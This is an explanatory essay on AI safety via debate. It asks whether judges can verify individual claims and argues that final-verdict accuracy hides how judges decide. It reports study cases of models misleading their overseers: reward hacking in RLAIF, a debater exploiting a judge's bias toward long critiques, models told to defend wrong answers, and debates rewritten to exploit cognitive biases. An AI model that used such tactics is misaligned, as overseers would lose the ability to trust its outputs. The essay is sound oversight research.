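# What Debate Experiments Leave Untested About Whether Judges Can Verify Individual Claims

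## How debate is meant to work and how it has been tested

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers are too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them. Developers can then train the systems by rewarding whichever one the judge picks. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to keep human supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

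Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* to address a limit of training on human feedback, which relies on people recognising a good answer. On a harder question, the answer may have a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong and need criticism in turn. Debate continues this exchange until the judge has enough information to decide.

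### The debate game

Both debaters receive the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge then picks a winner. Since one debater's win is the other's loss, training pushes each of them towards whatever persuades the judge. Irving and colleagues base their argument for debate on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they add that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

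The judge can keep up with stronger debaters because the debate narrows. Suppose a town wants to know whether its library overspent a budget of $900,000. The accounts have thousands of entries, but the judge has time to look at only one document. Alice, the first debater, says the library stayed within budget, and Bob says it did not.

1. Alice puts total spending at $880,000: $510,000 for staff, $210,000 for books and $160,000 for the building. Bob accepts the first two figures and disputes the third.
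2. Alice splits the building costs into $60,000 for heating, $30,000 for cleaning and $70,000 for a roof repair. Bob disputes only the roof.
3. Alice says the roof repair came to a single invoice for $70,000. Bob says the invoice is for $110,000.

The judge reads the invoice. If it is for $110,000, the library spent $920,000 and Bob wins. Alice's last statement is a leaf claim, which means the debate stops dividing the question there because the judge is supposed to be able to check the claim directly. The term comes from picturing all the possible arguments about a question as a branching tree. A debate follows one path down that tree, and the judge never sees the other branches. In this example, nobody audits the staff costs, and the judge accepts them because Bob, who wanted to win, did not dispute them.

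Several rules keep the debate on one path. A debater who abandons one line of argument for another loses. A debater wins by exposing a single flaw, even if the opponent's other points hold up. Irving and colleagues explain the rule for stopping with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of the answer after any of these statements, and would sometimes have been wrong. So the debate should end only when one debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement could change the judge's mind.

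### What the theory assumes about the judge

Irving and colleagues backed the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm that labels a statement "true" or "false". With one adviser, this judge can settle any problem whose solution is easy to check, and with two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomically long time.

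Their example is counting the prime numbers in an enormous range. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks a half she got wrong. Alice then splits that half the same way. For a range of about a million numbers, twenty halvings narrow the disagreement to one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

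More recent theory has greatly reduced how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one alleged error, and the judge looks only there. For an input of a million bits, the paper estimates that the judge reads around 20 bits, most of which just identify where to look. In the basic version of the proof, the check itself takes three bits: the result Alice claimed for the disputed step and the two values that went into it. The paper lists as an open problem whether debates between real language models behave this way.

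All of this depends on the judge deciding the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this. They model judges as "limited but free of error" and assume that debaters have unlimited computing power. Theorists have since done much to address the assumption about debaters, partly because of the discovery of obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false answer in which neither debater can locate the flawed step.

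Theorists have done much less about the judge. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let Bob object that Alice's argument is too fragile, instead of disputing one of its sub-claims. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on some subject support her. If she counts only 50 in her favour, Bob can win by showing that one misjudged paper would overturn her conclusion. If she counts 66 and the majority is really against her, at least a quarter of those 66 must be false, so Bob has a fair chance of finding one by picking at random. The rule makes sense where every step involves fuzzy human judgement. But after a set number of rounds a human still judges the last claim directly, and the mathematics represents that human as an oracle, which simply returns an answer when asked. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate does the same.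 In effect, the judge's answer about the last claim counts as the truth.

Irving and colleagues express unease about this point in their 2018 paper. They imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to one short inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". A person can sometimes see that a conclusion follows without knowing what the words in it mean. Irving and colleagues call it an empirical question whether people are any good at this and whether a debater could slip a hidden flaw past them.

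### The standard experiment

An experiment on debate needs debaters who outmatch the judge and questions whose answers the experimenters already know. In 2018, few AI systems outmatched people at anything that could be argued in words, so Irving and colleagues suggested showing the debaters something the judge cannot see. This gives the debaters an advantage in knowledge instead of reasoning. They added that whatever the debaters reveal from the hidden material must be genuine, since debating how a coin landed is not useful if the coin is never shown.

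The researchers who proposed debate first tested it on images of handwritten digits. A small neural network, acting as judge, identified 59.4% of the digits from six pixels chosen at random. When two debaters took turns choosing the six pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong digit, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The network weighed all six pixels together, so its verdict did not depend on a single disputed point. The researchers also informally tried a second game that was closer to the theory. Two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog until they disagreed about the colour of one pixel, and then one of them revealed that pixel.

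The best-known experiments since then have used stories. In a hidden-text debate, the debaters can read a source text and the judge cannot. The text usually comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset built to test reading comprehension. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, many of them old science fiction stories. The question writers read the whole text first. Other readers then tried each question under two conditions, either with no time limit or with 45 seconds to search the text and answer. For about half the questions, most of the timed readers answered wrongly. These questions make up the hard subset, on which untimed readers still score 89.1%. The untimed readers also marked the most tempting wrong option.

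Debate researchers take a hard question about a science fiction story, keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign a debater to each. Because the story is fiction and fairly obscure, the judge has almost no basis for choosing between the answers before the debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges estimated the probability that each answer was right before the arguments began, and in 91% of debates their estimates were between 45% and 55%.

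Their debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The interface highlighted these quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word. After each round the judge gave a new probability and chose whether to stop or to continue for a small points penalty. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters, with three rounds and a limit of 900 words for the whole transcript. Their software compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled it verified or unverified. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. They point out that without a system like this, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

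In both experiments the main result is final accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the right answer to the whole question. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the New York University team reasons that if debate can raise a judge who has not read the story to the level of someone who has, it might also raise human experts above their own level when they supervise something stronger. The speaker describes the hidden story as a proxy, chosen because repeatable tests of this kind are hard to build.

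Khan and colleagues also had a practical reason for hiding the text. They had first tried debates in which the judge was the same model as the debaters and had the same information. On nine of ten benchmarks, the judge did worse than a single model answering without a debate. Giving a weaker judge stronger debaters did not help either. They argue that a judge who already knows something about the subject can ignore the debate, while one who cannot see the story has to rely on it. These results came from 2023 models, but the resulting decision to hide the text has shaped much of the later evidence.

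### Consultancy

Final accuracy means little without a baseline. A judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, but doing better than that would show only that talking to informed people helps. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer with no opponent. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when, so a judge who always believes or always disbelieves the consultant scores 50%.

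Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters cannot tell true answers from plausible ones, the model learns to give plausible answers whether or not they are true. Consultancy makes that danger explicit by instructing the expert to mislead the judge in half the sessions. Unlike a debater, the consultant has no opponent. To keep the comparison fair, they doubled the consultant's length limits, so that the judge received as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

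Researchers have continued to compare debate with consultancy, including in experiments with no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with consultancy.

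An opponent can help a judge by exposing a false claim, which is what the 2018 proposal needs, or by bringing in a passage that the first debater preferred to leave out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes debate's advantage in the hidden-text experiments to the second kind of help, the passage evidence that reaches the judge.

### Judging a leaf claim and judging a transcript

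The judge in these experiments does a different job from the judge in the theory. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that in the original, stricter protocol "only a sub-component has to be judged to validate the entire debate", whereas their judges read the full transcript. Each debater makes several claims at once, some of them quotations and others readings of what the quotations mean. Debaters don't have to accept or dispute each point, and they can drop one line of argument and start another without forfeiting. The deciding claim, the one whose truth or falsity settles which answer is right, may be somewhere in those 900 words, but nobody identifies it or asks the judge about it separately.

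Bowman, an author of both story experiments, describes the set-up behind this line of work in a 2023 set of slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. One of his requirements is that the evidence in the arguments "should be checkable by the judge", and he describes the debate as an unstructured dialogue. This set-up keeps the 2018 proposal's requirement that the judge can check things but drops the procedure that was supposed to reduce everything to one checkable thing. In the story experiments, the judge can directly check the wording of a quotation, but whether that amounts to checking the claim it supports depends on the claim.

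In this format, the judge in the library example would read two short essays about the accounts, each with genuine extracts from the ledger. If the judge answered "over budget", the experiment would count a correct verdict, whether the judge had compared the invoice with Alice's figure or had been swayed only because Bob sounded more confident.

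## What it means for a judge to verify a claim

Debate needs a judge who can tell whether a leaf claim is true. The definition of verification has to cover false claims as well as true ones, because a judge who accepts everything gets all the true claims right.

Claim-level verifiability consists of two rates. The true-acceptance rate is the share of true claims the judge accepts. The false-acceptance rate is the share of false claims the judge accepts when a debater chose and presented them to mislead. Both rates depend on the judge, the evidence available and the effort spent. Suppose people who have not read a story see 250 characters of quotation for each claim and spend two minutes on it. If they accept 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, they can verify such claims moderately well. If they accept 90% of both, their verdicts don't help distinguish true claims from false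 ones.

Psychologists use a similar pair of rates in signal detection theory to measure separately how well an observer can tell a signal from noise and how readily they report one. The forum post *Can we trust the judge* proposes modelling debate judges this way, which would help distinguish a judge who is good at spotting lies from one who distrusts everybody.

A judge's false-acceptance rate depends heavily on whether a debater chose the false claims to mislead. If a judge would catch 90 of the 100 lies a debater could tell about a story, the false-acceptance rate on a random lie is 10%. But a debater trained to win against this judge will learn to tell the other ten lies, and the rate will climb towards 100%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same concern about research done by AI agents, where optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes among those that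 human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Five things that are not verification

An invented passage helps to separate verification from things that resemble it:

> "Who shut the valve?" the captain asked. "I never touched it," said Maro, wiping grease from his hands. Dessa said nothing. She had shut the valve herself, or so she had believed all morning. Now she remembered the handle coming loose in her glove with the water still running, and Maro taking the wrench from her and turning until it stopped. The pump was older than either of them.

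The debate is about who shut the valve. Bob argues that Maro did, which is correct, and Alice argues that Dessa did. The judge has not read the story.

The claim that Maro shut the valve is true whether or not anyone can check it. A judge who hears only the debaters' assertions cannot tell whether Maro or Dessa shut it, but a judge who also sees the sentence about the wrench easily can. A false claim can also be verifiable, since the same sentence lets the judge reject Alice's answer as reliably as they can accept Bob's.

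A genuine quotation doesn't prove a claim either. Alice can quote Maro's "I never touched it", which is in the story but is a lie. She can also quote the narrator's "She had shut the valve herself" and leave out the next seven words. Software can confirm with almost no errors that both quotations are in the text, but Alice wants the judge to accept that Dessa shut the valve. A slightly longer extract would expose the cut quotation, but to see that Maro is lying, the judge needs the sentence about the wrench, which in a full-length story might be many pages away.

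Some claims are true and easy to check but don't settle the question. The pump's age has no bearing on who shut the valve. The grease on Maro's hands is some evidence, but people who work around pumps get greasy for many reasons. A judge could check both claims correctly and still have to guess the answer. The deciding claim is that Maro turned the wrench until the water stopped. In the protocol that Li and colleagues analyse, the debaters agree in advance on a rule for combining sub-claims into an answer, such as a majority vote. People must also be able to verify easily that correct answers to the sub-claims would give the correct answer to the whole question. In a free-form debate, the judge must also verify the step from the evidence to the answer.

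An opponent's ability to refute a claim also differs from the judge's ability to verify it. Bob can answer Alice by quoting the sentence about the wrench. Alice might reply that Dessa is inventing a memory to excuse herself. If the judge cannot choose between these readings, Bob has refuted the claim without enabling the judge to verify anything. The reverse can happen with an obfuscated argument, where the opponent cannot find the flawed step but the judge might recognise it at once if it were pointed out.

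Finally, a judge can feel sure of a claim without having checked it. Maro's flat denial might be enough to convince the judge. Khan and colleagues labelled the causes of the 161 wrong verdicts among the 953 that their human judges gave. In 14 of them the judge had gone along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence for the wrong answer, and in 36 the judge had misread the transcript or missed key evidence.

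### Human judgement as the definition of correctness

Most debate theory does not allow for such mistakes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, represent human judgement as an oracle. This is reasonable because many of the things people want from AI systems have no definition apart from human judgement. Their example is a language model that drafts a law or a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and the meaning of a passage depends on how people interpret it. They therefore treat the human's answers as correct by definition and ask how few of those answers a debate needs.

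This makes the false-acceptance rate on leaf claims zero by definition.

Debate also has a version for human judges who do not always agree. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to review studies of caffeine and learning, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and puts the probability that a human rater would call it flawed at 75%. Bob objects, and the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Her claim is a prediction about raters, so she can win even if the study has no flaw, as long as about three-quarters of them see one.

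Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement "is fallible in many ways" and leave open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. A later post about the same model, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, lets the human oracle answer "I don't know". That accounts for judges who realise they don't know the answer, but a judge who believed Maro would not say "I don't know".

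### A judge who can get a check wrong

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, take the truth of a claim as fixed and let the human be wrong about it. They study a person who questions a single AI model and runs a series of checks before accepting its claim. There is no opposing debater, but their account of the judge applies to debate as well. Whoever uses their method has to supply and justify two numbers for each check:

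- The false-pass bound, *q*, is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the human carries out the check correctly, however the model answers.
- The execution bound, *c*, is the lowest probability that the human carries out the check correctly.

The check catches a false claim if the human performs it correctly and it exposes the problem, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). In the worst case, every check that the human gets wrong lets the claim through. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

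The main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. With ten sessions, the schedule must meet 100 requirements. Ten require each session to fit the availability of its speakers and room. The other 90 require each of the 45 pairs of sessions to avoid a speaker clash and a room clash. The organiser draws one requirement at random and checks it by comparing the schedule with the original records. Suppose the only conflict is that Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The organiser has a 1 in 100 chance of drawing the requirement this violates. In general, if a schedule violates at least one of *J* requirements, the chance of drawing a violated one is at least 1/*J*. The chance of missing the problem is therefore at most *q* = 1 − 1/*J*, or 0.99 here.

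If the organiser makes the comparison correctly 90% of the time, the bad schedule passes one check with a probability of at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.991. The probability that it passes 20 checks in a row is at most 0.991²⁰, or about 83%. Getting this below 5% takes 332 passed checks. An organiser who never made a mistake would still need 299, so the main difficulty is the small chance of drawing the conflict. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker, and would settle the question if the organiser made no errors.

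Human error does more damage to the true-acceptance rate, because a good schedule has to pass every check and the organiser might get any of them wrong. Suppose there are only five requirements and the model always supplies the right records. If the organiser is right 90% of the time, requiring sixteen passed checks keeps false acceptance below 5% but guarantees only a 19% chance (0.9^16) of accepting a good schedule. If the organiser is right 99% of the time, fourteen checks are enough and the guaranteed chance rises to 87%.

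Zhang and colleagues require the execution bound to hold even when a model gives accurate records in a form that makes them harder to compare, so an average success rate across participants cannot justify the bound. They also note that checking a claim against a source does not show that the source is right, which is the problem with quoting Maro.

The organiser has a complete list of requirements, so any bad schedule must violate something on it, and this is where the value of *q* comes from. Nobody can write such a list for the judge of a story who has to check the claim that Maro is lying. Researchers would have to measure how often judges accept false claims of this kind.

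### How many wrong judgements a conclusion can survive

Some conclusions can survive a few mistakes about their supporting claims. Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity. In their measure, an adversary overturns a conclusion by making a randomly chosen set of its supporting claims false, and tries to keep each claim's chance of being chosen as low as possible. If the adversary can reduce the largest of these chances to 1 in 4 but no lower, the sensitivity is 4.

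When a conclusion depends on 20 claims all being true, making any one of them false is enough to overturn it. If that one is chosen at random, each claim has a 1 in 20 chance of being false, so the sensitivity is 20. In the earlier example of a two-thirds majority of papers, at least a quarter of the supporting papers would have to be false to overturn the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 4. A single decisive mistake is much easier to hide in the argument with 20 essential claims.

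Sensitivity also limits how far errors can spread. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent condition called stability. If each sub-claim has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most 2% multiplied by the sensitivity. This limit is 8% for the two-thirds majority and 40% for the 20 essential claims, even if the errors tend to occur together. The multiplication repeats at each layer of an argument. With three layers of sensitivity 4, a 2% error rate at the bottom gives a limit of 128% at the top, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds 100%.

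Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise sub-claims. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, make a similar point about checking a single AI system without an opponent. They say that because human judgement is prone to error, a result that changes when a few human answers change does not mean much. They suggest rephrasing the question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

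But their mistakes may not be independent, since the same cut quotation could fool all three people. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes noise in human answers, which enough sampling can overcome, from systematic error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to such systematic errors.

The protocol of Li and colleagues also requires a lot from the judge. Bob picks sub-claims at random, weighted by how much each one matters. If Alice's answer is false and there are three layers of sensitivity 4, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false leaf claim, so the debate has to run many times. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle can do substantially better.

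An honest Alice wins every run in the proof because the oracle agrees with her about every leaf claim. If a real judge accepted only 95% of true leaf claims, she would win all 64 of 64 independent runs less than 4% of the time. A rule that rejected her answer after one loss would therefore reject almost every true answer. Using repetition to make up for Bob's small chance of finding a lie thus requires a judge who accepts nearly all true leaf claims.

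### Verifiable by whom, and with how much effort

People often call a claim verifiable without mentioning a judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate over a large change to a program, which narrows to a dispute about which version of a software library the live system uses. They say a human judge can quickly check this. An engineer with access to the live system can, but without access the same engineer must rely on what the debaters say.

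Effort matters even when the evidence is complete. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a person checks the product of two 20-by-20 grids of numbers. Redoing the whole multiplication would expose any error, but they assume that the person does it correctly only about 94% of the time, so a wrong product could pass about 6% of the time. Five smaller randomised checks, which take the same total effort, reduce that to about 3%. These figures are illustrative, and Zhang and colleagues say that people's reliability at such checks has not been tested.

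In simulations with language models, one judge's rates of accepting right and wrong answers varied with the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones without any change to the answer. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. These rates are for whole answers, not individual claims, but they show that a judge's rates should be reported together with what it was judging.

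In a further test on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet was told to defend wrong answers deliberately. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model and that its defence should be convincing. Haiku accepted more of Sonnet's unintentional mistakes (15%), probably because they were on questions that Haiku also found hard. Telling a model to lie evidently differs from training it to find lies that a particular judge will miss.

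Some claims can be called verifiable without specifying a judge. For example, anyone with a computer can check whether a sentence appears in a text. When complexity theorists call a solution easy to check, they don't name a person, but they do specify an algorithm as the judge and limit its running time to some polynomial in the size of the problem. Calling a claim about a story verifiable also requires specifying the judge and the resources available. Anyone with the whole story and an hour can verify who shut the valve, but the judge in a hidden-text debate has only the debaters' arguments and the extracts they chose.

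## Why the accuracy of final verdicts does not reveal whether claims were verifiable

Debate experiments mostly report final accuracy. A high figure can look like evidence that judges were able to tell true claims from false ones. The argument against reading it that way has four premises, each open to an objection:

1. A judge can pick the right answer without checking the deciding claim.
2. Final accuracy counts every right verdict alike, so very different judges can have the same score.
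3. When an answer rests on several claims, a judge's accuracy on the whole question can be much higher or lower than their accuracy on each claim.
4. Developers want debate for questions whose answers they cannot score, and whether a judge stays accurate there depends on where the accuracy came from.

### Right verdicts without a check

In the debate about the valve, the judge might decide for Bob only because Alice changed the subject. The verdict would be right, but it would rest on an indirect cue, which is anything that points the judge to the right answer without the judge checking a claim. Such cues may even be enough on their own. In the forum post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, dishonest debaters fooled the judge in only 1.9% of debates when it had no means of checking claims.

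One could object that Alice's evasion is itself evidence. She changed the subject because she had nothing better to quote from the story. If such cues arise only because one debater is defending the correct answer, a judge who follows them is still responding to the truth, though less directly.

Some cues do work like this, but others help whichever side uses them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then had a model rewrite one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a known bias. The new version might anchor readers on an early point, run longer, use professional jargon or include a logical fallacy. The opening statements and the other side's turns stayed the same.

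Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit. The rewriting shifted verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The sample was too small to establish an effect for any one technique. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

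Final accuracy can completely hide an effect like this. If both sides use the technique equally often, it raises accuracy by about 8.6 points in half the debates and lowers it by about 8.6 points in the other half. Average accuracy barely changes, even though style has changed about one verdict in twelve.

### Three judges with the same score

A simple model separates the two sources of accuracy:

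*A* = *v*·*c* + (1 − *v*)·*u*

- *A* is final accuracy.
- *v* is the share of debates in which the judge can check the deciding claim. The model assumes that a judge who can check it does.
- *c* is the judge's accuracy in those debates. (It is unrelated to the execution bound that Zhang and colleagues call *c*.)
- *u* is the judge's accuracy in the other debates, where there are only indirect cues to go on. Without useful cues, *u* is 0.5.

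A final accuracy of 84%, the figure Michael and colleagues found with human debaters, fits all three of these judges:

| Judge | *v* | *c* | *u* | Final accuracy | Final accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually checks | 0.8 | 0.925 | 0.5 | 84% | 84% |
| Never checks | 0 | – | 0.84 | 84% | 50% |
| Sometimes checks | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.767 | 84% | 68% |

The last column sets *u* to 0.5 and leaves the other values unchanged. Something like this might happen if both debaters answered every point and sounded equally confident. The judge who usually checks is as accurate as before, but the one who never checks can only guess.

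Cues can also mislead judges. Suppose dishonest debaters learned to exploit them so well that judges who relied on cues were right only 30% of the time. The three judges would then score 80%, 30% and 56%.

Final accuracy does limit which combinations are possible. Suppose a separate test showed that judges reach 60% accuracy from cues alone. Even a judge who made no mistakes when checking would have to check the deciding claim in at least 60% of debates to reach 84%. But calculating this limit requires a measurement of *u*, the accuracy from cues alone. Accuracy in consultancy is a poor substitute, because a judge who questions a lone consultant can still check some claims and misses any cue that only an opponent can provide.

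The model is also cruder than real judging, since a judge might partly check a claim and rely on the debater's confidence for the rest. Describing this would take more quantities, which would be even harder to determine from a single percentage. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes the general point that a correct verdict can be compatible with many different arguments for it.

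### When an answer depends on several claims

Even without cues, final accuracy can differ a lot from accuracy on single claims. Suppose five claims bear on a question, and the judge gets each one right 70% of the time, makes mistakes independently, and goes with the majority. The judge will get at least three claims right, and so reach the right verdict, about 84% of the time (31% for exactly three, 36% for exactly four, and 17% for all five). A judge who gets 30% of the claims wrong can therefore match the scores in the table.

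This is the reasoning behind the Condorcet jury theorem, with claims in place of jurors. Under the theorem, a majority becomes more accurate as the jury grows if the jurors are independent and each is right more than half the time (*Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*, 2026).

Independence is a strong assumption, because a judge who trusts the wrong debater may misjudge all five claims together. If the judge's mistakes always came together, the majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as the judge's accuracy on individual claims. Studies of AI juries suggest that errors can be far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in juries drawn from a single model, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the jurors always err together. On one benchmark, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.71 for one family of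 models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for another. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points.

Those figures describe several judges answering one question, whereas a debate judge is one person ruling on several claims. Nobody can infer the judge's accuracy on each claim from 84% without knowing how strongly the judge's errors across claims are correlated.

Final accuracy can also fall well below accuracy on single claims under Irving and colleagues' rule that exposing one flaw wins the debate. Suppose Alice's answer is right and rests on ten true claims, all of which Bob disputes. The judge gets each claim right 95% of the time, again independently. Alice wins only if the judge gets all ten right, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

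By contrast, if one of Alice's ten claims is false, the judge following the same rule rejects her wrong answer about 97% of the time. In some of those debates, the judge accepts the false claim but still reaches the right verdict by wrongly rejecting a true one.

Neither calculation applies to a strictly recursive debate, because it narrows to one leaf claim and the judge rules only on that claim. If the debaters always narrow the debate to the claim that matters, final accuracy is the same as accuracy on leaf claims. This is a good objection to the third premise and a reason to run such debates. But it doesn't apply to the story experiments, because there the judge weighs a whole transcript.

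It is also unclear which rule a person reading a transcript applies. In competitive debating, speakers lose marks for leaving points unanswered, and Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find the one-flaw rule unintuitive. If a judge has an independent 70% chance of assessing each of five claims correctly, requiring most of the claims to hold up would lead the judge to uphold 84% of right answers, while requiring all of them to hold up would reduce that to 17%.

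The rule also affects how much a small decline in judges' accuracy on individual claims changes the final verdicts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) leaves open whether debate "fails gracefully" as judges depart from the ideal. Under the majority rule with five claims, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% on each claim lowers final accuracy from 94% to 84%. When ten claims must all pass, a fall from 99% to 95% on each claim lowers the share of right answers upheld from 90% to 60%.

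### What low accuracy leaves open

Low accuracy does not prove that claims were unverifiable either. Khan and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts in their debates and attributed most of them to poor performance by the debater with the right answer, chiefly a poor choice of quotations. A judge who never sees the decisive passage cannot check the claim it supports, but might have checked it easily if the debater had quoted the passage.

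Judges can also stop too soon. Michael and colleagues found that about a quarter of the mistakes in their debates involved a judge who ended the debate after one round. They think this would be easy to fix by making judges wait for another round or rewarding them more for being right. Either change could raise final accuracy without making any claim easier to check.

### The case for looking only at verdicts

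A supporter of debate might accept all this and still argue that final accuracy is the right thing to measure. On this view, as long as the judge's verdicts reward right answers and not wrong ones, training favours right answers, however the judge reached each verdict.

Recent work at Google DeepMind supports this reply. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as rewards for training another. The danger is reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

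When Alice submitted solutions with no opponent, she learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. When a second debater, Bob, criticised each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and held up as training continued. Training on the true answers produced an accuracy of 77.3%.

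In their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only Alice's first answer when they deploy the system. Bob's role is to make the reward accurate, and they "mostly do not care about what precisely Bob is doing". He may even lie. In practice, he pointed out specific mistakes, but he also wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that the judge must rule against Alice. A developer seems to have little reason to object to this if Alice still gives more correct answers.

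Even someone who cares only about the incentive should measure it carefully. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI system chooses any answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore score above 90% on those problems without doing any supervision.

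One proposed measure compares the score the system would get by arguing for the true answer with the score it would get by arguing for the false one. If the judge would believe the truth with probability 0.8 and the lie with probability 0.6, the score difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. For OpenTrust the difference is zero, since lying scores as well as telling the truth. The score difference is a better measure of what training rewards. But in a debate between identical debaters who speak at the same time, it is equivalent to a measure of the judge's accuracy, so it also cannot show whether the judge checked the claims or relied on cues.

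### Where nobody can score the answers

The reply works as long as someone can confirm that the verdicts are right. Kenton and colleagues could, because their mathematics problems came with answers, which they kept out of the debate training and used only for measurement. But they want to use debate for tasks such as open-ended research and summarising long documents, which have no such answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* concludes that, when training on hard-to-supervise tasks in general, developers cannot evaluate performance directly and so must predict how behaviour will generalise.

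That prediction depends on where the judge's accuracy comes from. Suppose developers test the three judges in the table on stories and then use them to supervise research. The accuracy of the judge who usually checks will carry over if that judge can also check the deciding claims in research. The accuracy of the judge who never checks will carry over only if the cues still favour the truth. One condition could hold in research while the other fails, and the developers cannot tell from the shared score of 84% which judge they have.

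Training can change the cues even when the task stays the same. In preliminary experiments with no limit on the length of Bob's critiques, he learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long ones. He wrote more and more and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues solved this with limits of up to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that such limits could also prevent Bob from making a substantial criticism, which might let subtle flaws through.

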